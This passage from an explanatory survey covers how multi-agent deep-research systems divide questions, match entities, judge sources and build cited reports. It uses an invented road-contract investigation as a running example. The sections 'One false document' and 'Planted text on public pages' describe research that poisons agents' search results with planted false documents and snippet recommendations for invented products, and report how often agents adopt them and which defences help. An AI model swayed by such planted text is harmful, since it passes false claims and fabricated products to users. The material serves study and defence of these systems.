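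The new searches showed that Duroha's thesis was from 2023. They also found another award winner's 2019 thesis, whose acknowledgments gave a special mention to Nicholas Constant, the correct answer. The query about other students mattered because searching further for Duroha might only have produced more pages that mentioned him.

#### What happens as Argus adds subagents

Zhang and colleagues ran Argus on BrowseComp with different numbers of initial subagents, and compared it with simpler ways of combining separate searches.

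| Set-up | BrowseComp accuracy |
|---|---|
| One subagent alone | 55.0% |
| Eight separate subagents, majority vote | 56.2% |
| Eight separate subagents, another model combines their results | 56.5% |
| Argus, one initial subagent | 62.2% |
| Argus, eight initial subagents | 74.5% |
| Argus, 64 initial subagents | 86.2% |

Eight separate searches were barely better than one, probably because they kept finding the same evidence. Argus with one initial subagent beat both ways of combining eight searches. The comparison doesn't use equal resources, however, because Argus can send out more subagents to fill gaps, and Zhang and colleagues had trained its coordinator for the job.

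The Argus paper tested the graph's own contribution by keeping the searches identical and changing only what the coordinator saw when it wrote the answer. Argus scored 74.5% with the full graph, 72.0% without the labels for support and contradiction, and 69.3% with the same evidence and claims as plain text. The graph format therefore accounts for about 5 of the 18 points by which Argus beat the combined answers of eight subagents. The follow-up searches and the training probably explain most of the rest.

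Accuracy was still rising at 64 subagents, but each gain of about five percentage points required doubling the subagents' token use, which grew from 0.4 million to 25.6 million per question. The coordinator wrote its answer from a view of the graph that grew to only 21,500 tokens, about 1/1,200 of what the subagents had used. This compression is far more severe than in *CompAct-Bench*, but the coordinator could send subagents back to the web whenever the graph showed a gap.

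The training rewarded the coordinator for useful follow-up searches. For each attempt, a judge scored an answer written after those searches, R_with, and one written before them, R_without. The reward was

R = clip(R_with + 0.5 × (R_with − R_without), 0, 1)

where "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the searches raised the score from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward was 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The extra term only matters when the judge gives partial marks. With scores of just 0 and 1, the clipping would cancel it.

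Argus can't find information that is behind a paywall or not on the web, and like other teams it has to wait for its slowest subagent. Its BrowseComp scores measure only how well it finds answers, not how well it would write a report.

### Matching people and companies

A team can connect two findings only if it recognises that they concern the same person or company. Computer scientists call this entity resolution. *LEAD* (2025), a paper on identifying who wrote scientific articles, explains that this is difficult because different people may share a name, and one person may appear under several names because of spelling or transliteration.

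Shared names make the right record harder to find. *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need* (2026) examined 144,523 paper titles and found 148 papers that introduced something called PRISM. Given the same kind of clue about a paper's content, a keyword search ranked the right paper first 85.1% of the time if its name was unique and 59.4% if other papers shared it. The figures may differ for people's names, but a subagent searching court files for Paul Brandt faces the same problem.

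Merging two people into one is a worse outcome. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave two versions of Claude 372 borderline pairs of researchers and asked whether each pair was one person. Both models were confident that seven of the pairs were. A manual check confirmed six, but the seventh was two people, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim. Both models had given too much weight to the co-authors the two shared, so their agreement did not guard against the error.

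This result is awkward for the road case because the team is looking for shared associates. Two cousins named Paul Brandt who work in the family business could have the same address, lawyer and colleagues. A date of birth or a signature would be better evidence of identity than shared acquaintances, however many there are.

The opposite problem arises when one person has two names. In an example from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), an agent found a woman's birth name given as both Prevett and Robertson. It planned to trust its preferred source and search for more about Prevett, which could not have explained the name Robertson. A second model changed the plan to a search for the history of her names, which showed that Robertson was her second husband's surname. The agent's first guess was right, but its original search could not have revealed a mistake.

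*mimeo* (2026) presents a program that collects a well-known person's public work. Before collecting anything, the program runs one web search and has a model decide whether the name could refer to several people. If so, the user picks one, or the program stops. This check would be less reliable for the director of a small company, because a single search may not show other people with the same name.

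In the road case, it would be safer to keep separate graph entries for the Paul Brandt in the deed and the Paul Brandt in the court file. The team would then record a separate claim that they are the same man, which would need its own evidence. Matching dates of birth would support the claim, and conflicting dates would contradict it. The team would merge the entries only after confirming the claim, because a false match can cause errors in every later finding about either man.

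### Links that no subagent sees

Even with unambiguous names, a team can miss the connection between two facts if they are in different context windows. Psychologists call a similar problem in human groups a "hidden profile". The facts that everyone knows favour a plausible but inferior answer, and the facts that reveal the right one are spread among the members. According to *Consilience* (2026), the HiddenBench test gave 65 such problems to groups of agents running on 15 models. The groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though their members together had all the facts they needed. Larger models did not reliably do better.

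More communication does not fix this by itself. *Silo-Bench* (2026) reports 1,620 experiments in which each agent held part of the information. The agents exchanged it readily but consistently failed to combine it into a correct answer. These were test problems with facts handed out in advance, whereas a real team also has to find them.

In the road case, different subagents may read the deed and the court file that together tie the official's brother-in-law to the holding company. The subagent reading the deed was asked about the official's family, so it might report that the brother-in-law "owns half of a house" and leave out the co-owner, Paul Brandt. The coordinator then couldn't make the connection by comparing the reports.

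One remedy is to instruct every subagent, in its brief, to list all the people, companies and addresses in its documents, with dates of birth or registration numbers where available. An ordinary program can compare the lists and pass possible matches to the coordinator, so subagents don't need to guess which names will matter. If the team still misses a connection, developers can use the traces to find out where it was lost. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) does this for conflicting claims by recording which agents read them, which agents report them and whether the final report mentions the conflict.

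### Stopping too early and searching too long

Agents often stop before they have enough evidence. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study called SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered too soon in 76.5% of their runs. It also cites CaRT, which found that models may stop based on how many turns they have taken rather than whether they have found the decisive fact.

In *CAVEAT* (2026), a test with simulated online shops, GPT-5.6-Sol failed 50 runs in the hardest setting. In each failed run, it bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results and never reached the best product.

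An external check can prevent some of these early stops. In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a program outside the agent rejected an apparently finished result and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The answer didn't change in that run, but the extra work gave better grounds for accepting it.

Other agents keep searching when they should give up. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents could recognise a result as useless and still query the same source again. When agents knew their action limit, doubling it from eight to sixteen roughly doubled their calls to a failing source without making them more successful. But when allowed to answer without evidence, one small model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of the questions whose source would have recovered after three failures. The instructions changed when the agents stopped,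 but not whether they had a good reason to stop. Most of these results come from small models, and larger ones may handle instructions better.

*When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) instead bases the decision on signs of progress: how many new documents the agent is finding, how similar its latest queries are and which parts of the question it hasn't covered. The agent continues while it keeps finding new, relevant documents. If no more turn up while part of the question is still open, it gets a prompt to try another approach. It stops when the search is exhausted. The rule would catch a subagent that kept rephrasing the same query about the official's cousins, but a lack of new documents doesn't prove that no relevant document exists.

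### "Don't Stop Early"

Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Early*, describe a system that sets its stopping conditions in advance. They work at the software company Salesforce, and their system prepares sales staff for meetings by combining public information with the company's own records. It rests on three design choices:

- **An outline before any search.** The system expands the request into detailed sub-questions and reviews the list for gaps. It does this without search tools, so that whatever is easiest to find doesn't shape the outline.
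- **Information only where a step needs it.** A planner turns the sub-questions into steps and records which steps depend on others. Independent steps run in parallel, and each agent receives results only from the steps its own work depends on.
- **Conditions for stopping.** Before an agent begins a step, it writes down what it must collect. It then keeps searching until it judges that it has met those conditions.

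In one example, a step on Japan's elderly population required the agent to report the number of people aged 65 or over and their share of the population in 2020, 2030, 2040 and 2050, plus the rate of change between decades. The agent had to consult three named organisations and note any disagreement between them.

The planner can add steps for leads that turn up during the search, such as the holding company in the road case, but the plan becomes final after a fixed number of rounds.

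Choubey and colleagues tested the system on ten customers, using a checklist of 124 questions that a good report should answer. Their main score is the percentage of questions that a report answers in enough detail to earn at least 4 out of 5. With public sources only, the system scored 71.94%, compared with 60.00% for Gemini's deep research product and 59.67% for OpenAI's. Two open-source teams that used the same model as the Salesforce system scored 46.36% and 49.80%. Access to internal records raised the system's score to 82.09%. The researchers then removed parts of the design:

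| Version | Score | Public searches | Internal searches | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.09% | 327 | 90 | 47 |
| One step at a time, without recorded dependencies | 76.40% | 368 | 112 | 222 |
| No stopping conditions for agents | 73.67% | 224 | 64 | 43 |
| No review of the outline | 70.75% | 216 | 65 | 42 |
| No outline | 67.30% | 198 | 57 | 40 |

Without stopping conditions, the agents made almost a third fewer searches and their reports became less useful, which suggests that they stopped too early. Running the steps one at a time took nearly five times as long and lowered the score, even though every agent could see everything that earlier steps had produced.

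The gains were smaller on DeepResearch Bench, where a simplified version with a single research agent scored 53.40, compared with 52.44 for the best competitor and 51.51 for the underlying model with web search alone. The sales test is small, and its main score measures how specific and usable the details are, with no separate check of whether they are true.

A stopping condition set in advance can cause endless searching if it requires finding something that doesn't exist. For example, an agent can't satisfy "Find the tie between the owner and the official" if there is no tie. A better condition, which the agent can meet whether or not a tie exists, is "Search the register, the court files and the property records for these six names, and list every match and every search that found nothing."

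## How agents judge sources, and how sources mislead them

A team can divide a question well, track every lead and still write a false report because it trusted the wrong page. Subagents often choose pages on very little information. In the model of Yu and colleagues, a search returns a short list of results, each with a title, web address and snippet, and the agent must fetch a page to see the rest. It can then judge the page by its search rank, site, date and author, and by whether other pages agree.

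### What an agent can tell from a page

A page's search rank reflects its estimated relevance, and many site owners write their pages to rank high. People testing Anthropic's Research feature noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs that ranked lower. Content farms are sites that mass-produce articles designed to rank well. Anthropic says that adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped, but it gives no figures.

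The name of the site or publisher also influences language models. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the birth date of an invented person. They first asked for the fact without naming any sources, then attributed each table to an invented source. They measured a model's source preference, SP, as the change in the probability it gave to the answer in table A:

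SP = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources. If that probability rises to 70% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user, SP is +0.20. Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

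In the road case this ranking would usually help, since the company register is a better source on shareholders than a forum post. But the ranking is based only on the source's label, so it can't be used to detect an outdated entry.

An agent can check a source's date and author only if the page gives them, and even then it may ignore them. The blog post *researching with agents* (2025) describes GPT-5 citing a 12-year-old forum post about an actor's remarks. GPT-5 called the post "reporting", didn't mention its age and didn't look for the original remarks, although it called the claim an allegation.

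### When agreement is only copying

Agreement between pages is strong evidence only if each page has an independent source for the fact, rather than copying the others. Suppose three pages report that Paul Brandt sold his stake in the holding company in 2021. A local newspaper ran the story first, quoting one unnamed person. A business site then rewrote the newspaper's story, and a trade blog summarised the business site's version, both without checking the claim.

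Assume that the newspaper would run such a story with probability 0.8 if the sale took place and 0.2 if it didn't, and that the team had considered both possibilities equally likely. The newspaper story alone makes the odds of a sale 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. An agent could then treat the other two pages in either of two ways:

- As independent reports of the same quality, they raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98.5%.
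- As copies, they add nothing, because they would have repeated the newspaper's story whether or not it was true. The odds are 4 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, still 80%.

If the agent counted pages, it would put the risk of error at about 1.5% when it is really 20%. Argus enters each web page only once in its graph, but this doesn't prevent the mistake because the three articles have different addresses. The team has to trace each article back to its origin and record that origin with the claim. Matching phrases, unnamed sources or spelling mistakes suggest copying. A share transfer filed with the register would be separate evidence.

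Models appear to be swayed by repetition. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse a model's preference for the more credible one. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and older models, so they don't show how often an agent with search tools would make the same mistake.

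### One false document

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how research systems respond to false material that looks credible. For each of the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench, they prepared a false conclusion and checked by hand that it was false. A language model then wrote documents supporting it in the style of papers, news stories, blogs and social media posts, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low standing. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. The false documents recommended a software feature that doesn't exist and claimed that 92% of research groups in the field used it.

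The researchers inserted these documents into the search results of two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, and published nothing on the web. They ran each system on three different models. They counted a report as adopting the false conclusion only if it endorsed that conclusion, not if it merely mentioned or refuted it.

Without false documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With a single one, 54.7% did on average. More documents made little difference, with the rate peaking at 61.0% for three and falling to 58.3% for five. The stage at which they entered mattered much more:

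| When up to three false documents entered | Reports adopting the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| In the first search | 40.5% |
| In later searches | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 85.5% |

Later research can contradict or crowd out a false document found early, but not one found just before writing. WebThinker adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the false documents came in the first search, and in 87.7% when they came just before writing. Its apparent resistance therefore probably came from the later research, not from a careful check at the end. In the road case, a damaging claim found in the last round needs at least as much checking as one found in the first.

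The position of the false documents in the search results hardly mattered, with adoption at 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last. Rank may therefore affect which pages an agent sees more than how far it trusts them. Appearance had a larger effect. Documents written like academic papers misled agents in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. The standing of the institution made a smaller difference, with rates of 61.0% for high-standing institutions and 46.2% for low-standing ones.

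Zhu and colleagues also measured how often a system retrieved at least one false document and, in those tasks, how often its report adopted the false conclusion. Multiplying the two shares gives the adoption rate across all tasks. WebThinker had similar adoption rates on two models, but the underlying shares differed. On Intern-S1-Pro, it retrieved false documents in 72.0% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 76.4% of those, for an adoption rate of 55.0%. On Qwen3.5, it retrieved them in 98.0% of tasks and adopted the conclusion in 51.0% of those, for a rate of 50.0%.

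Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. But the researchers had to supply the documents through its interface for local sources, and a product may reasonably give a user's files more weight than web pages.

Before the experiment, Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models with search tools had each classified as misleading, so the result doesn't measure how well models detect falsehoods in general. The five included all three models that ran DeerFlow and WebThinker. These three had classified the documents as misleading when asked to check them, yet often relied on them when asked to write a report.

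The researchers tried two defences on DeerFlow, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76% of reports, depending on the model. The first was an instruction to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent sources supported it, with a warning about sources that only repeat the same unsupported claim. This lowered the range to 37 to 57%. The second was another agent that checked the finished report claim by claim, which brought the range to 20 to 58%.

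Using both defences gave the best result for two models, with a low of 15%. For the third, the combination (62%) did worse than either defence alone (57% and 58%). The checking agent searched the same contaminated results, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation.

These rates apply when an agent can find a false document written for the exact question. They don't measure how often that happens on the real web.

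### Planted text on public pages

If agents rely on pages that anyone can edit, an attacker can mislead them by altering those pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) put 176 questions on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and investments, to the open-source systems STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages from sites whose users write the content, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17 to 23% of the URLs the systems retrieved. The same few pages kept appearing for differently worded questions, so one altered page could influence many reports.

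The researchers simulated the attack by changing what the search tool returned, without editing the real pages. For each topic, they added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the snippet of one frequently retrieved page.

| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Of those, reports naming the invented entity | Reports naming it, across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
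| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, apart from rounding. OmniThink was the most resistant, probably because it passes on only the passages most similar to the section it is writing. Surrounding the planted text with genuine content gave limited protection. In a separate test with whole Reddit threads, the planted text made up less than 4% of what the systems retrieved, yet 30 to 53% of the reports exposed to it named the invented entity.

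After an early draft of the paper became public, moderators of a forum on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this kind of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues then ran Co-STORM on 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports named a compound that doesn't exist.

All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so the rates may differ for current models. For commercial products, the researchers only counted citations, because an attack would have meant publishing false text on the web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI's product. A low share doesn't prove that a product is safe, since a page can influence a report without being cited.

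Zhang and colleagues examined three kinds of defence:

- **Blocking user-written sites** stops the attack but also removes genuine experience. The researchers regard this as a serious cost, although Co-STORM's quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and would miss much of the loss.
- **Screening text before the agent uses it** worked poorly. Statistical detectors look for unnatural wording, but the planted text was more fluent than ordinary posts. A filter would have tended to remove the genuine ones.
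- **Checking the finished report** for anything unusual also failed. An attacked report was more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other.

An investigating team could instead treat user-written pages as leads. If a forum comment names the road firm's real owner, the team can look for that person in the register and the court files, but the comment alone shouldn't support a sentence in the report.

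### When sources disagree

A misleading page does less harm if the report tells the reader that other sources contradict it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats a conflict as substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different figures or dates, or reach opposing conclusions. Differences in how much detail sources give don't count, so "Brandt resigned in 2021" and "Brandt resigned in March 2021" are compatible, but a 2023 article calling him the current director conflicts with both. An agent fails the paper's test if it blends conflicting sources into one conclusion without saying that they conflict.

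Agents often do something similar by taking one side. *DRNOISE* (2026) contains 100 tasks whose answers an agent must work out from several records. In one, the agent must find the supplier that had a current safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier. The researchers added one ordinary-looking trade article that named a different supplier.

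| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Previously correct answers that switched to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |

In the run the researchers traced, GPT-5.4 retrieved the false document and at least one truthful record on every task, so it usually had some sign of the conflict. But it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and found a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. When the researchers gave it all the records along with the false document, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. Its main weakness was therefore that it stopped searching before it had collected the evidence, though in some runs it gave the false answer even when it had the refutation.

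A formula from the paper shows how much harm early stopping can do. Suppose that disproving a false claim takes *m* steps and the agent has a probability *s* of giving up before each one. Even if it always answers correctly after finishing the check, it gives the false answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m

If an agent has a 10% chance of giving up before each of five steps, its chance of giving up before finishing is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A larger search allowance doesn't help an agent that stops before using it.

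A general instruction to verify the evidence raised GPT-5.4's score from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to between 64 and 67. The researchers wrote those instructions knowing how the test could mislead the model, so a team facing an unknown problem would probably gain less.

A team can miss a conflict when its two halves reach different subagents, just as it can miss the link between the deed and the court file. For *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, researchers altered figures in the documents of 11 legal review tasks to create 73 conflicts, then compared three set-ups at similar cost:

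| Set-up | Retrieved both conflicting figures | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Team whose coordinator leaves all reading to subagents | 68.7% | 13.2% |
| Team whose coordinator may read documents and chooses when to delegate | 62.8% | 24.2% |

The team that had to delegate found more of the evidence but flagged slightly fewer conflicts. Its subagents reported both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had retrieved.

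Even when both figures reached the coordinator, it flagged 72.2% of the conflicts where both came from one subagent and 17.1% of those where they came from different subagents. The samples were small (72 and 35 conflicts), but a single agent flagged 33.3% of the first group and 28.6% of the second, so the second group doesn't seem to have been much harder in itself. In the road case, the team could give one subagent both the register entry and the news story about Brandt's resignation, even if other subagents also read them.

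Some agents don't mention a conflict because their output has no place for it. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) created contradictions between an agent's stored memory and its instructions for a procedure. Over 1,383 runs, agents stated the conflict in 5.1%, stopped to ask in 5.9% and disclosed nothing in 89.0%. Most of the runs ended in a tool call, and 98.8% of those calls came with no explanatory text. The test didn't involve web pages or reports, but it suggests that every brief could require the subagent to list the documents that disagree and what each says.

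When Schuster and colleagues added a "Can't be answered" option to their multiple-choice questions, most models still usually picked one of the two conflicting answers. With no sources named, the largest version of OLMo-2 gave that option an average probability of 0.2%, while one version of Qwen2.5 gave it 59.4%.

### What the open web leaves out

Good judgement of sources can't make up for records that an agent never sees. Some public pages block automated access. Reddit rejected page requests from all three systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked, so the systems saw only search snippets of about 25 words. A newspaper's paywall can similarly limit an agent to the headline and opening lines, even though the article might clear Brandt in its final paragraph. A subagent should therefore state whether it read the whole document or only a preview.

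Other records may not be freely available online. A register might charge for each filing, and a local court might keep older files on paper. An agreement for one person to hold shares for another might be in a lawyer's office. If the team has only search and page-fetching tools, adding subagents won't help it get these documents, and if it keeps searching, it may fill the gap with weaker sources.

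Investigators can learn some facts only by asking people. A former employee may know who really gave the orders at the road firm, and the official may have an innocent explanation for a payment that looks suspicious. Someone has to interview them, decide whether to believe their answers and protect anyone who speaks in confidence. An agent with only search and page-fetching tools can draft the questions but can't conduct the interview.

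The report should list searches that found nothing separately from records that nobody could open. A human investigator who reads "We found no tie in the online register or court index, and we could not open the paper court files from before 2015" knows where to look next.

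## How findings become a cited report

A correct finding from a good source can still become a false sentence in the report, because several agents usually rewrite it, each seeing only what the previous one passed on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as players whisper it down a line.

### One finding from page to report

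Suppose a subagent in the road case finds a court file about the holding company. One passage might change as follows on its way into the report:

| Stage | Text | Citation | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | "The claimant alleges that Paul Anselm Brandt, a director, holds the company's shares for another person. The court makes no finding on this point." | – | – |
| Snippet | "Paul Anselm Brandt, a director, holds the company's shares for another person." | Court file | The allegation now reads as a fact, and the court's comment is gone |
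| Subagent's note | "Paul Brandt holds the company's shares for someone else." | Court file | The middle name and the directorship are gone |
| Coordinator's draft | "Brandt is a front for the company's real owner." | Court file, register | The wording now suggests concealment, and the register says nothing about it |
| Final sentence | "The firm's real owner hides behind Paul Brandt." | None | Both citations are gone |

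The first handover did the most damage, because nobody could tell from the snippet alone that the court hadn't ruled. The subagent's note summarises the snippet accurately, so comparing the two wouldn't reveal a problem.

Anthropic recommends that subagents save some results to files and send the coordinator only a reference, so the results reach the report without further rewriting. This works best for structured results such as code, reports and charts. In the road case, a list of directors and their dates could go straight into the report. But saving the snippet to a file would not restore the missing words "The claimant alleges".

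### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall measures what share of the sentences that need a citation are supported by the sources they cite. Citation precision usually measures what share of the citations support their sentence at least in part. If recall is low, readers can't confirm many of the claims, and if precision is low, they waste time checking links that don't support the text.

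Here is a ten-sentence report on the road case:

| | Sentence | Citation | Does the citation support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This report examines who owns the road firm. | None | No citation needed |
| 2 | The firm's only shareholder is a holding company. | Register | Yes |
| 3 | Paul Brandt has been a director of the holding company. | Court file | Yes |
| 4 | He resigned in 2021. | Register, news story | The register does, the news story doesn't |
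| 5 | He owned the holding company. | Court file | No, the file only calls him a director |
| 6 | He owns a house with the official's brother-in-law. | None | Citation missing, although the deed says so |
| 7 | The official awarded the firm four contracts. | Council minutes | Yes |
| 8 | The contracts were worth €3 million in total. | Council minutes | In part, as the minutes give only three of the four values |
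| 9 | The firm dates from 2009. | Register | Yes |
| 10 | The firm therefore has a link to the official's family. | None | No citation needed |

Eight sentences need a citation (2 to 9), and the cited sources fully support five of them (2, 3, 4, 7 and 9), so recall is 5/8, or 62.5%. The report contains eight citations, because sentence 4 has two and sentence 6 has none. Six of the eight at least partially support their sentences, so precision is 6/8, or 75%.

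Sentence 10 needs no citation because it draws a conclusion from earlier sentences. The judge model that Hirsch and colleagues used also exempts previews, transitions and summaries. But sentence 10 answers the question, and neither measure tests whether it follows from the earlier sentences. A writer could also raise recall to 100% by deleting sentences 5, 6 and 8, which would remove the evidence about the house.

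Readers who only click on a few of a report's links may overestimate how well the sources support its claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, asked 14 models to answer research questions with citations, then checked whether each link worked, was on the right topic and supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims.

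Some of those failures may come from how the test assigns citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, even if it was meant for only some of them.

### A test that finds the agent at fault

Developers can tell from low recall that something went wrong, but not where. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tested each agent against the text it had received. They studied the three systems that led the open-source ranking of DeepResearch Bench in May 2026: NVIDIA's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

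All three systems have a search component that condenses web pages into snippets or summaries, researcher agents that write notes from them, and a coordinator that produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the chapters. Hirsch and colleagues ran each system on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question.

A judge model, GPT-5 mini, first discards sentences that need no citation. It then takes each remaining sentence through the following steps and stops at the first failure:

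1. Find every passage in the agent's input that supports the sentence. If the passages together don't fully support it, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. Remove the passages that have no citation. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Look for the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is an **uncited output**.
4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence. If they no longer support it, the error is **insufficient citations**.

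A sentence that passes all four steps counts as correct. A program also checks that the passages from the first step appear word for word in the input, so the judge can't invent support.

The AI-Q runs contain examples of each error. In one hallucination, the coordinator cited a study of Japanese consumers for points that appeared nowhere in its input. The study did discuss some of those points, so it may have been in the model's training data. In a case of uncited input reliance, the coordinator repeated a researcher's unsourced remark about interpreting trading models and attached a journal article to it.

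The uncited sentence was about Warren Buffett's plans for his company's holdings in 1992. The researcher's note had cited Buffett's letter to shareholders, but the coordinator left the citation out. The sentence with the insufficient citation was about how long central banks hold certain reserves. It cited one World Bank document, but its figures came from another.

For verbatim snippets, the judge only decides whether the full page supports the snippet. The court-file snippet above would fail because it leaves out the claimant. The subagent's note would pass because the method treats whatever an agent received as correct.

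The method traces errors in the final report back to where they began. It first compares each sentence in the report with the cited web pages. If the pages don't support the sentence, it checks the coordinator's work and stops if it finds a mistake there. Otherwise, it follows the supporting passages back to the agent that wrote them and checks that agent's work in the same way.

### Where the mistakes began

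| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Mistakes in search summaries | 62.0% (several pages each) | 0.9% (one page each) | 14.9% (one page each) |
| Mistakes by researcher agents | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Mistakes by the reporter | No reporter | 61.6% | No reporter |
| Mistakes by the coordinator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |
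| Citation recall of the final reports | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Final-report errors that began at the coordinator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |

The search components made few mistakes when they condensed one page at a time, while AI-Q's summaries, which combine all the pages found for a query, had a mistake rate of 62.0%. Combining pages probably makes it harder to keep each fact with its source, but the use of different models may also have affected the rates. AI-Q gets its summaries from an outside search service, while MS-Agent uses GPT-5 nano.

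Onweller and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied how many tool calls a single agent could make while searching. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that the cited pages supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links were as good as before, so the models seem to have trouble matching facts to pages. An agent team can limit how much each agent reads, but the coordinator still has to combine the notes.

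In AI-Q, the coordinator made fewer mistakes than the researcher agents but caused 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. This is possible because many of the researchers' mistakes never reach the report, while the coordinator writes all of it. The method also tends to raise the coordinator's share, because it traces errors backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. In the court-file example, it would stop at the missing citations in the final sentence and never reach the faulty snippet. The 84.7% therefore includes sentences in which an earlier agent may also have made a mistake.

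About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's coordinator were citation mistakes, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's coordinator, citation mistakes made up 99% of errors. Some of MS-Agent's reports cited the identifiers of the team's internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader. A developer could probably fix much of this with a program that replaces each identifier with the web addresses of the note's sources.

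TrajectoryKit's problem was more serious, because 95% of the errors in its reports were hallucinations. Its coordinator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on DeepResearch Bench's measure of overall quality.

TrajectoryKit runs every agent on one small model, gpt-oss-20b, while the other two give their coordinators stronger models than their researchers. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that model strength affects the type of error more than team layout does, but they didn't run the same system with different models to test this.

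Some errors in AI-Q's reports began before the coordinator's step, and the coordinator passed them on while doing its own job correctly. In one run, the search service's summary included a claim that a new office of the US Space Force would share its tracking data with NASA and others. This claim did not appear in any of the pages the service had retrieved. A researcher agent repeated it in its notes, and the coordinator then wrote in the report that the data would go into shared databases, with three links to real articles.

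In another run, a researcher agent invented a scheduling feature for one of Google's cloud services, including commands for it, and cited the official documentation. The coordinator condensed the researcher's note into a general remark about schedules. The remark matched the note but was harder to recognise as false because it left out the made-up commands.

### Two repairs

Hirsch and colleagues used 50 questions to test two changes to AI-Q, each on its own. The first replaced the researchers' notes with the snippets of the pages the notes cited, so that the coordinator worked from the most reliable text in the system. The second added an instruction to the coordinator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

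| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI-Q | 64.5% (± 3.9) | 87.6% (± 3.0) | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% (± 4.1) | 94.1% (± 2.0) | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% (± 3.2) | 91.0% (± 2.3) | 52.6 |

The original version's recall is higher here than the 58.7% above because this test used more questions. Both changes raised recall by about five points and had little effect on report quality. The figures after ± are standard errors, which indicate how much a score might vary with a different sample of questions. If the scores were independent, a five-point difference would have a standard error of five to six points, so chance could explain the gain. Since all three versions answered the same 50 questions, comparing them question by question might show more clearly whether recall improved. The 6.5-point gain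 in precision from using snippets is somewhat better evidence of an improvement.

The instruction changed which mistakes the coordinator made. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of its errors, but all citation mistakes together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the share of other citation mistakes rose from 22% to 47%. The coordinator may have started adding citations to sentences it would previously have left uncited, and sometimes chosen the wrong ones.

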